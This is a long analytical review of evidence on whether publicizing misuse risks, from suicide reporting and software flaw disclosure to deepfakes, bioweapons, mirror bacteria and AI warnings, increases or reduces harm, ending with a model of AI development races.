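A text can be one of the causes of a model's behaviour without its author being to blame, and the two sides might agree more than they appear to. Developers can do much more about the problem than any single author. They can remove documents, add others or change the later training, and the story experiment used only 14 million tokens. One forum user compared the situation to a world where writing tests for a program could introduce bugs into it. Programmers there would look for a way to keep the tests from causing bugs rather than give up testing.

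The AI Futures Project likewise argues that if the effect turns out to be real, developers can leave misalignment scenarios out of the data or give models special instructions about them, which is far more practical than getting the whole world to stop discussing AI. Developers could also use the effect by training models on a million stories about AIs that behave well. Anthropic regards HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and the Terminator as "baggage" for any AI, and similarly wants to add better role models to the data.

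Adding text is probably easier than deciding what to remove. Even one of Anthropic's critics would leave out stories about psychotic machines, since a model loses little without them. The case for removing an essay on why a system with almost any goal might seek power is weaker, because a model could learn the same lesson from the Spanish conquest of the Americas or from what happened to horses once people had cars, and no developer is going to remove history from the training data. A model with internet access could also find whatever its training had left out, and might draw its own conclusions about why it was left out.

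## Statistics on imitation and attacks after publicity

People can learn harmful acts from descriptions, so voice-cloning fraud might rise after news reports about it. This is hard to check because researchers often count AI misuse from news reports, so more coverage raises the count even if misuse hasn't increased. Suicides and computer attacks have better records, because governments register suicides whether or not newspapers mention them, and security software logs attacks automatically.

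### News about suicide

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after publicity about suicide. It is named after the hero of a Goethe novel, whose suicide young men across Europe reportedly imitated. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies that compared suicides before and after news coverage. Its main results come from the 20 most reliable studies, some of which count towards more than one row of this table.

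| What the media reported | Studies | Change afterwards | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | 14 | 13% more suicides | 8% to 18% |
| The method the celebrity used | 11 | 30% more deaths by that method | 18% to 44% |
| Suicide in general | 5 | 0.2% more suicides per extra article | −0.3% to 0.8% |

The rise in suicides by the reported method suggests that the details in news coverage affect what people do. Some people may only have switched methods, but that can't explain why the total number of suicides also rose after celebrity cases.

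The result for general reporting does not rule out a 0.8% increase in suicides per article. At that rate, ten extra articles would mean about 8% more suicides. The studies usually followed deaths for only a day, and they combined all kinds of articles, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out.

Most of the 31 studies used interrupted time series analysis. Researchers model the trend and seasonal pattern in deaths before the news, project them forward, and compare the projection with the actual number of deaths. This method can show that deaths rose more than expected after the news, but it can't rule out that something else changed in the same weeks.

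Comparing figures from before and after coverage is also misleading when the harm prompts the coverage. Suppose a newspaper writes about a type of fraud whenever reports of it jump from their usual 100 a month to 120. The next month's figure will probably be back near 100, so the articles will seem to have cut fraud by a sixth even if nobody read them. If fraud is growing steadily, higher figures will follow every article even if no reader copied the fraud.

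This problem mostly doesn't arise with celebrity deaths, because reporters cover them whether or not suicide is already rising. The 13% figure is therefore fairly good evidence of a real effect, though it may be too high. Studies that found little or no effect seem to be missing from the published research, and the estimate falls to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues include the less reliable studies.

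They also left out studies of methods that were rare before the coverage began. A warning about a new kind of AI misuse resembles those cases more than the ones in the table, since it may introduce readers to something they had never heard of. The 30% figure could therefore understate the effect of publicizing an unfamiliar act. However, part of the Werther effect probably comes from identifying with an admired person, and few people admire anonymous fraudsters.

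### Guidelines and stories of coping

The World Health Organization and many national bodies ask journalists who report on suicide to leave out the method, avoid sensational headlines and tell readers where to find help. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of such guidelines from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of reports that did not describe the method rose by about a third, and the share that gave accurate facts about suicide and its prevention rose by 56%.

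It is much less clear whether the guidelines saved lives. Only three studies counted deaths, and together they found 3% fewer suicides, with a confidence interval from 16% fewer to 11% more. The largest fall was in Austria, mainly in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines.

Coverage can also help. Several studies have linked stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis to fewer suicides or less suicidal thinking. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in *The Magic Flute* who decides against suicide. Scotti Requena and colleagues mention a song named after a crisis line's phone number, which substantially increased calls to the line. Reporting guidelines have historically put little emphasis on stories about getting through a crisis, and it is uncertain whether the guidelines led journalists to publish more of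 them.

A report on AI fraud could likewise leave out the fraudsters' method and describe a target who hung up and called back on a number they already had. But a story of coping helps the same people whom other coverage might harm, whereas a fraud story would have to teach potential victims how to protect themselves or persuade potential fraudsters that the trick no longer pays.

### Attackers and repairs

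When a software flaw is published, attackers learn where to strike and everyone else learns what to repair. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) presents a simple model of both effects. If n is the share of computers that have the flaw and θ is the share of those whose owners have repaired it, an attacker who makes k attempts can expect kn(1 − θ) successes. Attacking is worthwhile if the gain from those successes exceeds the cost of the attempts plus the cost of writing or obtaining an attack program.

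Publicity raises m, the share of attackers who know about the flaw, and may make attack programs cheaper. Repairs raise θ. As long as attacking still pays, the number of successful attacks is proportional to m(1 − θ).

Suppose 1% of attackers know about a secret, unrepaired flaw, and publication raises that to 40%. Successful attacks would become 40 times as common, and owners would have to repair 97.5% of computers to return to the earlier level. Without any repairs, about nine days of attacks would do as much harm as a year of attacks before publication. If 40% of attackers already knew and publication raised that to 50%, repairing 20% of computers would be enough. Publication is therefore safest when many attackers already know about the flaw, a repair is ready and people install it quickly.

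In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, but 15 of the 18 flaws had each been used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

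That figure counts different versions of malicious files, not victims. Attackers can produce many versions of one file by repackaging it, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase. Disclosure also allowed software makers to issue fixes and antivirus firms to recognise the attacks, so the number of successful attacks may have risen much less than the number of file versions. The few people attacked before disclosure had almost no defence.

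Arora and colleagues tried to measure both effects directly. They used 14 decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to exploit a flaw had to be an attack. They tracked 328 randomly chosen flaws over nine periods of about a week in 2002 and 2003, and compared the flaws that had become public with those that were still secret.

By this comparison, publishing a flaw without a repair added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a repair for a known flaw removed 0.48. The first estimate is fragile because it averages eight period-to-period changes, three of which account for all of it, while the other five average about zero. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. When the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between flaws in another way, publication added only 0.11 attacks, and attacks increased after a repair. In a third model, which allowed for the time since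 each event, attacks again jumped after publication and fell sharply after a repair for a known flaw.

A patch can help attackers because comparing the old program with the new one may reveal the flaw. For flaws that attackers exploited, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if a patch was released at the same time, and 40 days after if it was not. But the decoys recorded attempted attacks, and an attempt on a patched computer does no harm, so attacks could become more frequent while the damage fell.

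*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full and limited disclosure of security flaws. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, especially when people were reporting many flaws at once. According to a seminar summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers used the flaw more intensely at first and abandoned it sooner. This is worse for people who need time to install a fix but may be better for those who never install one.

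Publicity can also speed up repairs. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which software makers released repairs sooner when they faced early disclosure. A study that counts only attacks after publication would miss this benefit.

### How quickly attacks come now

Defenders have much less time than they did when Arora and colleagues collected their data. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018. Kutscher (2026) puts the latest figure at minus seven days in *M-Trends 2026*, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers had secretly used for months could lower this average a lot.

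Publication still seems to set off attacks. CrowdSec, which collects reports from 500,000 servers, tracked 332 exploited flaws from late 2024 to mid-2026. According to its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), 36% came under attack within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Publishing more detail may speed up attacks further. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that attackers used 91% of exploited flaws with published demonstration code within 48 hours.

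These percentages leave out the flaws that nobody attacked, which are the great majority. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 published in the first half of 2026. The median delay in Garrity's data was much longer, at 80 days, probably because the count includes old flaws that attackers started exploiting late. In 2025 the median was 120 days.

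Repairs are slower than the fastest attacks. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to be using. Shorter disclosure deadlines put pressure on software makers but may leave their customers less time to install a repair before details of the flaw are published. Google's Project Zero team, for example, now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw and will cut that to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026).

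Garrity's data also allow a rough check on one warning about AI. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that attackers could use AI to find flaws and hijack systems. If the warning had prompted a rush of attacks, more flaws should have been attacked soon after they were published. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. But less than three months of this period came after the warning, and the total could have stayed steady because better defence offset an increase in attempted attacks.

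How well the comparison with software applies to AI depends on who can fix the problem. If somebody publishes a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can change the system for every user at once, which is faster than waiting for millions of people to update their computers. Nobody can do that for a model people have already downloaded. Most targets of voice-cloning fraud have no software fix and have to learn to check a caller's identity, which could take much longer than 87 days.

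### Sexual deepfakes after laws and news coverage

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three online forums where people share sexual images, including deepfakes of real people made without their consent. A new American law had made this abuse a federal crime, and a notorious website for such deepfakes shut down a week after the law's passage became all but certain. They compared the forums' deepfake sections with their sections for other pornography using synthetic control. This method estimates what would have happened without an event by combining several comparison groups, weighted so that together they match the group of interest before the event.

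People shared and requested more deepfakes after the law and the website's shutdown than the comparison predicted, and some of the forums gained new contributors. Publicity may have brought in some of these contributors, but users of the closed website also needed somewhere else to go. The study measures the combined effect of the law, the shutdown and the news about both, so it can't show what a warning alone would do.

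Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the leading websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Visits to one of the sites that reporters mention most often had more than doubled. Coverage may have attracted users to it, or reporters may write most about sites that are growing. Advertising is another possible cause, as Meta had run at least 9,156 adverts for such tools since 10 September.

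New technology can produce the same pattern. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that communities devoted to making these images formed within months of the release of a powerful image generator in 2022. Reports involving generative AI to the main American tip line for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The tools became better and more widely available as the warnings multiplied, so misuse would have risen along with coverage even if no reader had copied anything from the news.

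*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate the influence of public attention on deepfake incidents from that of tool availability. It estimates the availability of deepfake tools from the popularity of eight software projects, and measures attention by worldwide searches for "deepfake". After allowing for the tools and the general trend, months with search interest one standard deviation higher had 1.88 times as many recorded incidents, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.121). The paper treats it as a possible sign that attention leads people to discover and report more incidents. Attention might also inspire imitators, or shocking incidents might prompt more searches, and monthly totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

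A sudden rise in searches for a tool would not show whether more people intended to misuse it. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of online searches about suicide because the data did not separate people looking for help from people looking for harmful material. Someone who looks up a deepfake tool after reading about it could be a would-be abuser, a victim, a worried parent or a journalist.

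Publicity has prompted some action against AI nudifiers. App stores removed dozens of them after press coverage, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Legal action has also had some success. In Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, the city attorney says that 11 of the websites first targeted have shut down, at least in California. It is harder to show that these measures reduced the abuse. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found that the industry as a whole had adapted to two years of moderation, lawsuits and regulation.

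Press reports may increase the use of chatbots that criminals sell to one another for writing scams and malicious code. Testing this would require sales records or counts of active users from before and after a report. A seller's claim to have gained customers would be poor evidence because it also serves as advertising.

None of these studies of AI misuse isolates the effect of a warning. To help measure it, a newspaper group could publish the same report a week earlier in some randomly chosen regions than in others, and researchers could compare visits to the tools from each region. Randomizing the timing would remove the problem of coverage following incidents. Visits would still measure interest rather than abuse, so the researchers would also need to count new victims, many of whom may not know that the images exist.

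## Case records of publishing or withholding a misuse warning

Memos and interviews sometimes show where an attacker got an idea, which counts of attacks cannot. Individual cases also show what authors chose to publish, what they withheld and what happened next.

### Data, ideas and attention

Much of the vocabulary for these cases, including the term "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts such hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, knowing that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A demonstration that the bomb works also shows others that their effort will not be wasted.

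An attention hazard can arise even when both the idea and the data are already public. Somebody who wants to do harm has to search countless methods for the most effective one. Experts who publicly discuss the worst weaknesses do part of that search for them, and the better the experts are at identifying those weaknesses, the more they help. A fact can be public for years without anybody who has a motive to misuse it thinking of it, so "everybody knows this already" is a poor defence of a warning.

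Leaving out the details of a method removes the data hazard but not the other two. But Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms of information without weighing them against the benefits, though he would like to think that studying a risk usually reduces it.

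### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to the head of its military committee, Muhammad Atif, about chemical and biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller said the computers had been stolen from Atif's office.

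The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reports that al-Zawahiri and Atif started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The second was working in Kandahar when the invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. He tried to restart the work in Indonesia but failed to persuade a specialist to help, and Malaysian police arrested him that December. Harmouch (2026) argues in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that what American forces found in Afghanistan disproved the view that al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons was theoretical or exaggerated. Still, the anthrax programme led to no known attack.

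Al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague, so his message is good evidence of where the suggestion came from, but it is weaker evidence that warnings caused the programme. Osama bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Former CIA director George Tenet traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Tenet's account and al-Zawahiri's could both be true if the attack created the ambition and the warnings suggested a means.

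One of those warnings may have come from the US defence secretary, William Cohen, on television in November 1997. He held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of this reportedly turned up in Afghanistan. Al-Zawahiri seems to have been struck by how easy his enemies made the weapons sound, but they misled him about this. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, had also failed with anthrax. Officials could have asked for better defences without stressing how simple an attack would be.

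A public promise not to use a weapon can suggest to others that it is useful. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites research on Japan's biological weapons programme before and during the Second World War. When Western powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began to develop its own.

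### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI warned that people could use its new language model, GPT-2, to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and online comments. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It then released larger versions in stages, ending in November with the full model, which has about 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the staged release allowed OpenAI to study the risks and benefits of each size before releasing the next. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might lead the company to change its plans for the largest.

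Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could do the same and that withholding the model was futile (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat (OpenAI, *GPT-2 1.5B release*).

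The delay may have given others time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, but the most likely reason so little misuse was seen is that GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected more misuse once such models wrote more reliably and coherently. If the model's weakness is the reason, the case did not test whether publishing was dangerous or whether waiting helped.

OpenAI also drew criticism for publicizing the delay. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, the fanfare would have drawn misusers' attention to it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as a rehearsal. He said the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes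 research, and OpenAI had to create one because none existed.

Some researchers thought the danger was a reason to publish. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay because he considered such models harmless. Later, when his own team released a model, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them to develop defences. For the same reason, a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code. But the team found in tests that when a detection program was used to discard the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anybody with a copy of the detector could select fakes in the same way.

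### A drug-design program that proposed poisons

In 2020 a Swiss conference on weapons threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to explain how people might misuse its drug-discovery software. The company's scientists later wrote that they had never considered this in decades of using computers to improve health. They set the software to look for poisons instead of medicines. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists did not make or test any of the molecules, and chose not to narrow down the list.

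Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published a short paper about the experiment in 2022. In the talk *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins described how much they left out. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before the four submitted it. The four removed details themselves, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. Readers could not see the method, although reviewers could.

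Governments responded quickly. Within months, Ekins and his co-authors had briefed the White House, and Ekins had spoken to officials who coordinate export controls on chemical weapons and taken a call from the FBI. Newspapers and broadcasters worldwide covered the story. Ekins concluded that publishing had got more people to engage with the problem, but still asked, "should it have even happened?"

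The cuts protected the data, but readers could still learn the idea from the title. If specialists had never thought of it, many of the people responsible for defence probably had not either, and would-be poisoners may not have. Ekins lists no attempt to copy the work, but anyone who tried would have had good reason to hide it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the software made weapons easier to develop. If designing a molecule is a small part of developing a weapon, the paper was little help to misusers, but it was also a weaker reason for governments to act.

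### AI companies' reports of misuse

AI companies also have to decide whether to publish a warning when they catch customers misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In November it reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts and published outlines of both operations.

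These reports concern attacks that have already happened, so at least one attacker already has the idea. The reports might still give it to others, and a real break-in is more convincing than a laboratory test. They can also help other AI companies and possible victims recognise the same pattern. But some security specialists complained that the November report lacked the technical traces that would have let them look for the intruders or check Anthropic's account. A company may have good reasons to omit such details. It also has a commercial interest in how it describes an attack, because an account of a sophisticated attack advertises the power of its model and its own vigilance.

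### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but natural life mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would be an artificial cell made from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium, and it could infect people, animals and plants.

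Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces how enthusiasm for mirror life turned to alarm. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and recommended research towards mirror bacteria. Chemists had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, and *Wired* magazine had raised it in 2010, but the field had not taken it seriously. If a warning gets too little attention for potential misusers to notice it, everyone else can miss it too.

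Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, studied the risks of mirror life with funding from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the other leading scientists he consulted found one. A growing group then spent months trying to disprove the danger. While preparing to publish, they briefed American security officials, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders. A draft of the resulting paper, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, was marked confidential and not for further circulation. The paper appeared in *Science* in December 2024.

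The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* acknowledges that it draws attention to something potentially destructive, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. It gives two reasons for publicity in this case. First, well-meaning researchers unaware of the danger would probably create mirror bacteria eventually, and might even make them hardier for convenience. Second, creating one within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. Reckless or malicious people could not do that without help from scientists and funders, who could refuse once they knew the risk.

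The warning seems to have changed many scientists' minds. James Smith, a co-author who now runs a fund devoted to the problem, told 80,000 Hours that everybody who had said they wanted to make mirror life was now calling for it not to be made. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they will not pay for research leading to one. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* for the public.

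Governments have moved more slowly. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that few people outside specialist circles knew of mirror life and that governments had yet to set out policies on it. Smith's main remaining worry is that malicious people might eventually make mirror bacteria, perhaps with help from AI. The publicity may have made that slightly more likely, but it is too early to know.

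Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. Zhu and others object to a broad moratorium on early research that could lead to medicines. If they are right, the warning's main harm will be lost research, which can happen without an attacker.

The case for publishing a warning about mirror bacteria was unusually strong because the people most likely to make them would stop if they understood the danger, and anyone who would ignore the warning was unable to make them. The same reasoning does not apply to voice-cloning fraud, where the tools are cheap and the people most likely to misuse them do not care about the harm.

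### When publicity helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. They gain most if they are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain most when they did not know about the problem, a solution exists and they can spread it easily.

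The risk of publishing also depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing something easy to discover is fairly safe if the attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already. If they are numerous and unskilled, publication may give many of them an idea they would never have found themselves, even an easy one.

Suppose 100 people are able and willing to carry out a particular misuse of AI, but only 40 know of the idea. If each of those 40 tries it once a year and 5% succeed, they cause 2 harms a year. A published warning raises the number who know to 60. If it also prompts defences that cut the success rate to 2%, harms fall to 1.2 a year, but if the defences cut it only to 4%, harms rise to 2.4. In this example, the warning reduces harm only if the success rate falls below about 3.3%.

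If publicity increases the number of people who know about an idea by half, it therefore has to cut the success rate by a third to keep the number of successes from rising. If only 5 of the 100 had known at first and publicity raised that to 25, it would have to cut the rate by four-fifths. The example assumes that newcomers are as competent as those who already knew, which probably overstates the harm of publicity. It also treats all harms as equal, but for an idea that could kill millions, one extra success would outweigh any number of prevented frauds.

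Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that publishing AI research will help defenders as often as disclosing software flaws does, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits that nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is mainly about research, code and models. It applies less well to plain warnings, which give an attacker less to work with. For a social weakness, a warning may even be most of the available defence. But they also point out that just warning society about fake text could burden people and make them distrust true information, as happened in several of the deepfake experiments.

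They also reject the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Each author can truthfully say this, so if everybody relied on it, the field would publish everything. They suggest that authors ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding information can hide mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories eventually studied the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the warning was at least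 partly mistaken.

In 2011 an American advisory board recommended against publishing two studies of how bird flu might spread between mammals. The public argument that followed made it widely known which research the experts considered dangerous. Lewis and colleagues advise deciding what to publish before the work begins, because a late attempt to suppress a result draws attention to it.

Outsiders also need information to hold AI developers to account. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets people see what laboratories are working on, which they would need to know to judge whether the work is ethical and safe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection to early regulation illustrates a conflict between regulators, who may reasonably ask for proof that a danger is practical, and researchers, who may reasonably refuse to publish that proof. Confidential briefings can give regulators the proof,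 but then the public has to trust both researchers and regulators.

Companies also have a commercial motive for secrecy. Bostrom's list includes the intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's valuable knowledge. Withholding a model's details protects a developer from competitors even if it doesn't prevent misuse, so a company's claim that publication would be dangerous deserves more scrutiny when the company would also lose money by publishing.

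Biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* disagreed over whether current practice on information hazards was too secretive or not secretive enough. One reader of the mirror bacteria report welcomed it for giving outsiders a concrete danger to discuss. The reader wrote that biosecurity had previously seemed so secretive that people could not tell how serious its risks were.

### Telling some people first

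There are options between publishing a warning in full and withholding it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria briefed governments first, and researchers who find software flaws usually tell the manufacturer before the public. To see what this can gain, suppose that in the earlier example defences take six months to cut the success rate from 5% to 2%, and the attempts are spread evenly over the year.

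| Who learns of the danger | Harms in the first year | Harms in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everybody at once | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Defenders now, the public after six months | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Defenders only | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Immediate publicity does slightly more harm than silence in the first year, because 20 more people try the idea before the defences are ready. Telling defenders first avoids this. Never telling the public works best, but only if the defenders can do the whole job in private. A few AI companies might manage that by changing their models, but if the defence depends on millions of people checking who is calling them, a private warning cannot reach them. If a private warning cut the success rate only to 4%, the last row would settle at 1.6 harms a year, more than with full publicity.

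Authors can also limit what they publish. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for the research organisation RAND. Reviewers give a finding separate scores from one to five for the probability and impact of misuse, and these scores place the work in one of four categories. Low-risk work goes ahead freely, high-risk work may continue with its methods or data withheld, and in rare cases RAND stops the project. An independent body checks the judgements. The scores depend on guesses that may be wrong, but the process requires people to record their reasons before they have a striking result to announce.

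A public warning about AI fraud is usually most useful when it covers who is at risk, what the approach looks like to the victim and what to do about it. The developer, but not the public, needs to know which program cloned a voice and how the fraudster got past its safeguards, and a researcher can report those details privately. If the developer then does nothing, the researcher can still publish.

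## The historical record: whether warnings about powerful AI sped its development

The biologists who had wanted to make mirror bacteria gave up the idea once they understood the danger. Critics of AI warnings say the opposite happened with AI, and that writers who spent years arguing it could decide humanity's future drew founders, investors and governments into building it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this claim about Yudkowsky, writing that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" in a post that the newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental task a person can.

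### The letter about a German bomb

The best-known precedent is from 1939. Early that year, two German scientists announced the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicist Leo Szilard was among those who feared that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Szilard worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August. The *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt received the letter in mid-October and ordered action that eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

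The United States had its first atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. Germany had already surrendered, without coming close to building one. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt probably mattered less than its fame suggests. The government's first uranium committee spent only a few thousand dollars on research, and the large programme began after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The letter was also private, and physicists everywhere already knew about fission. It warned of a German bomb, which never existed, so it was not strictly self-fulfilling. But it helped create a different danger by persuading the US government to hurry in case Germany built a bomb first.

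### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how such a fear affects safety. Each team in the race has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

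Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but a tenth of its wins would be disasters, so its chance of winning safely would be 49%. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to take risks. In the model's equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses safety x/2. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is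 42%.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, however, where skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, the race is safer when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own.

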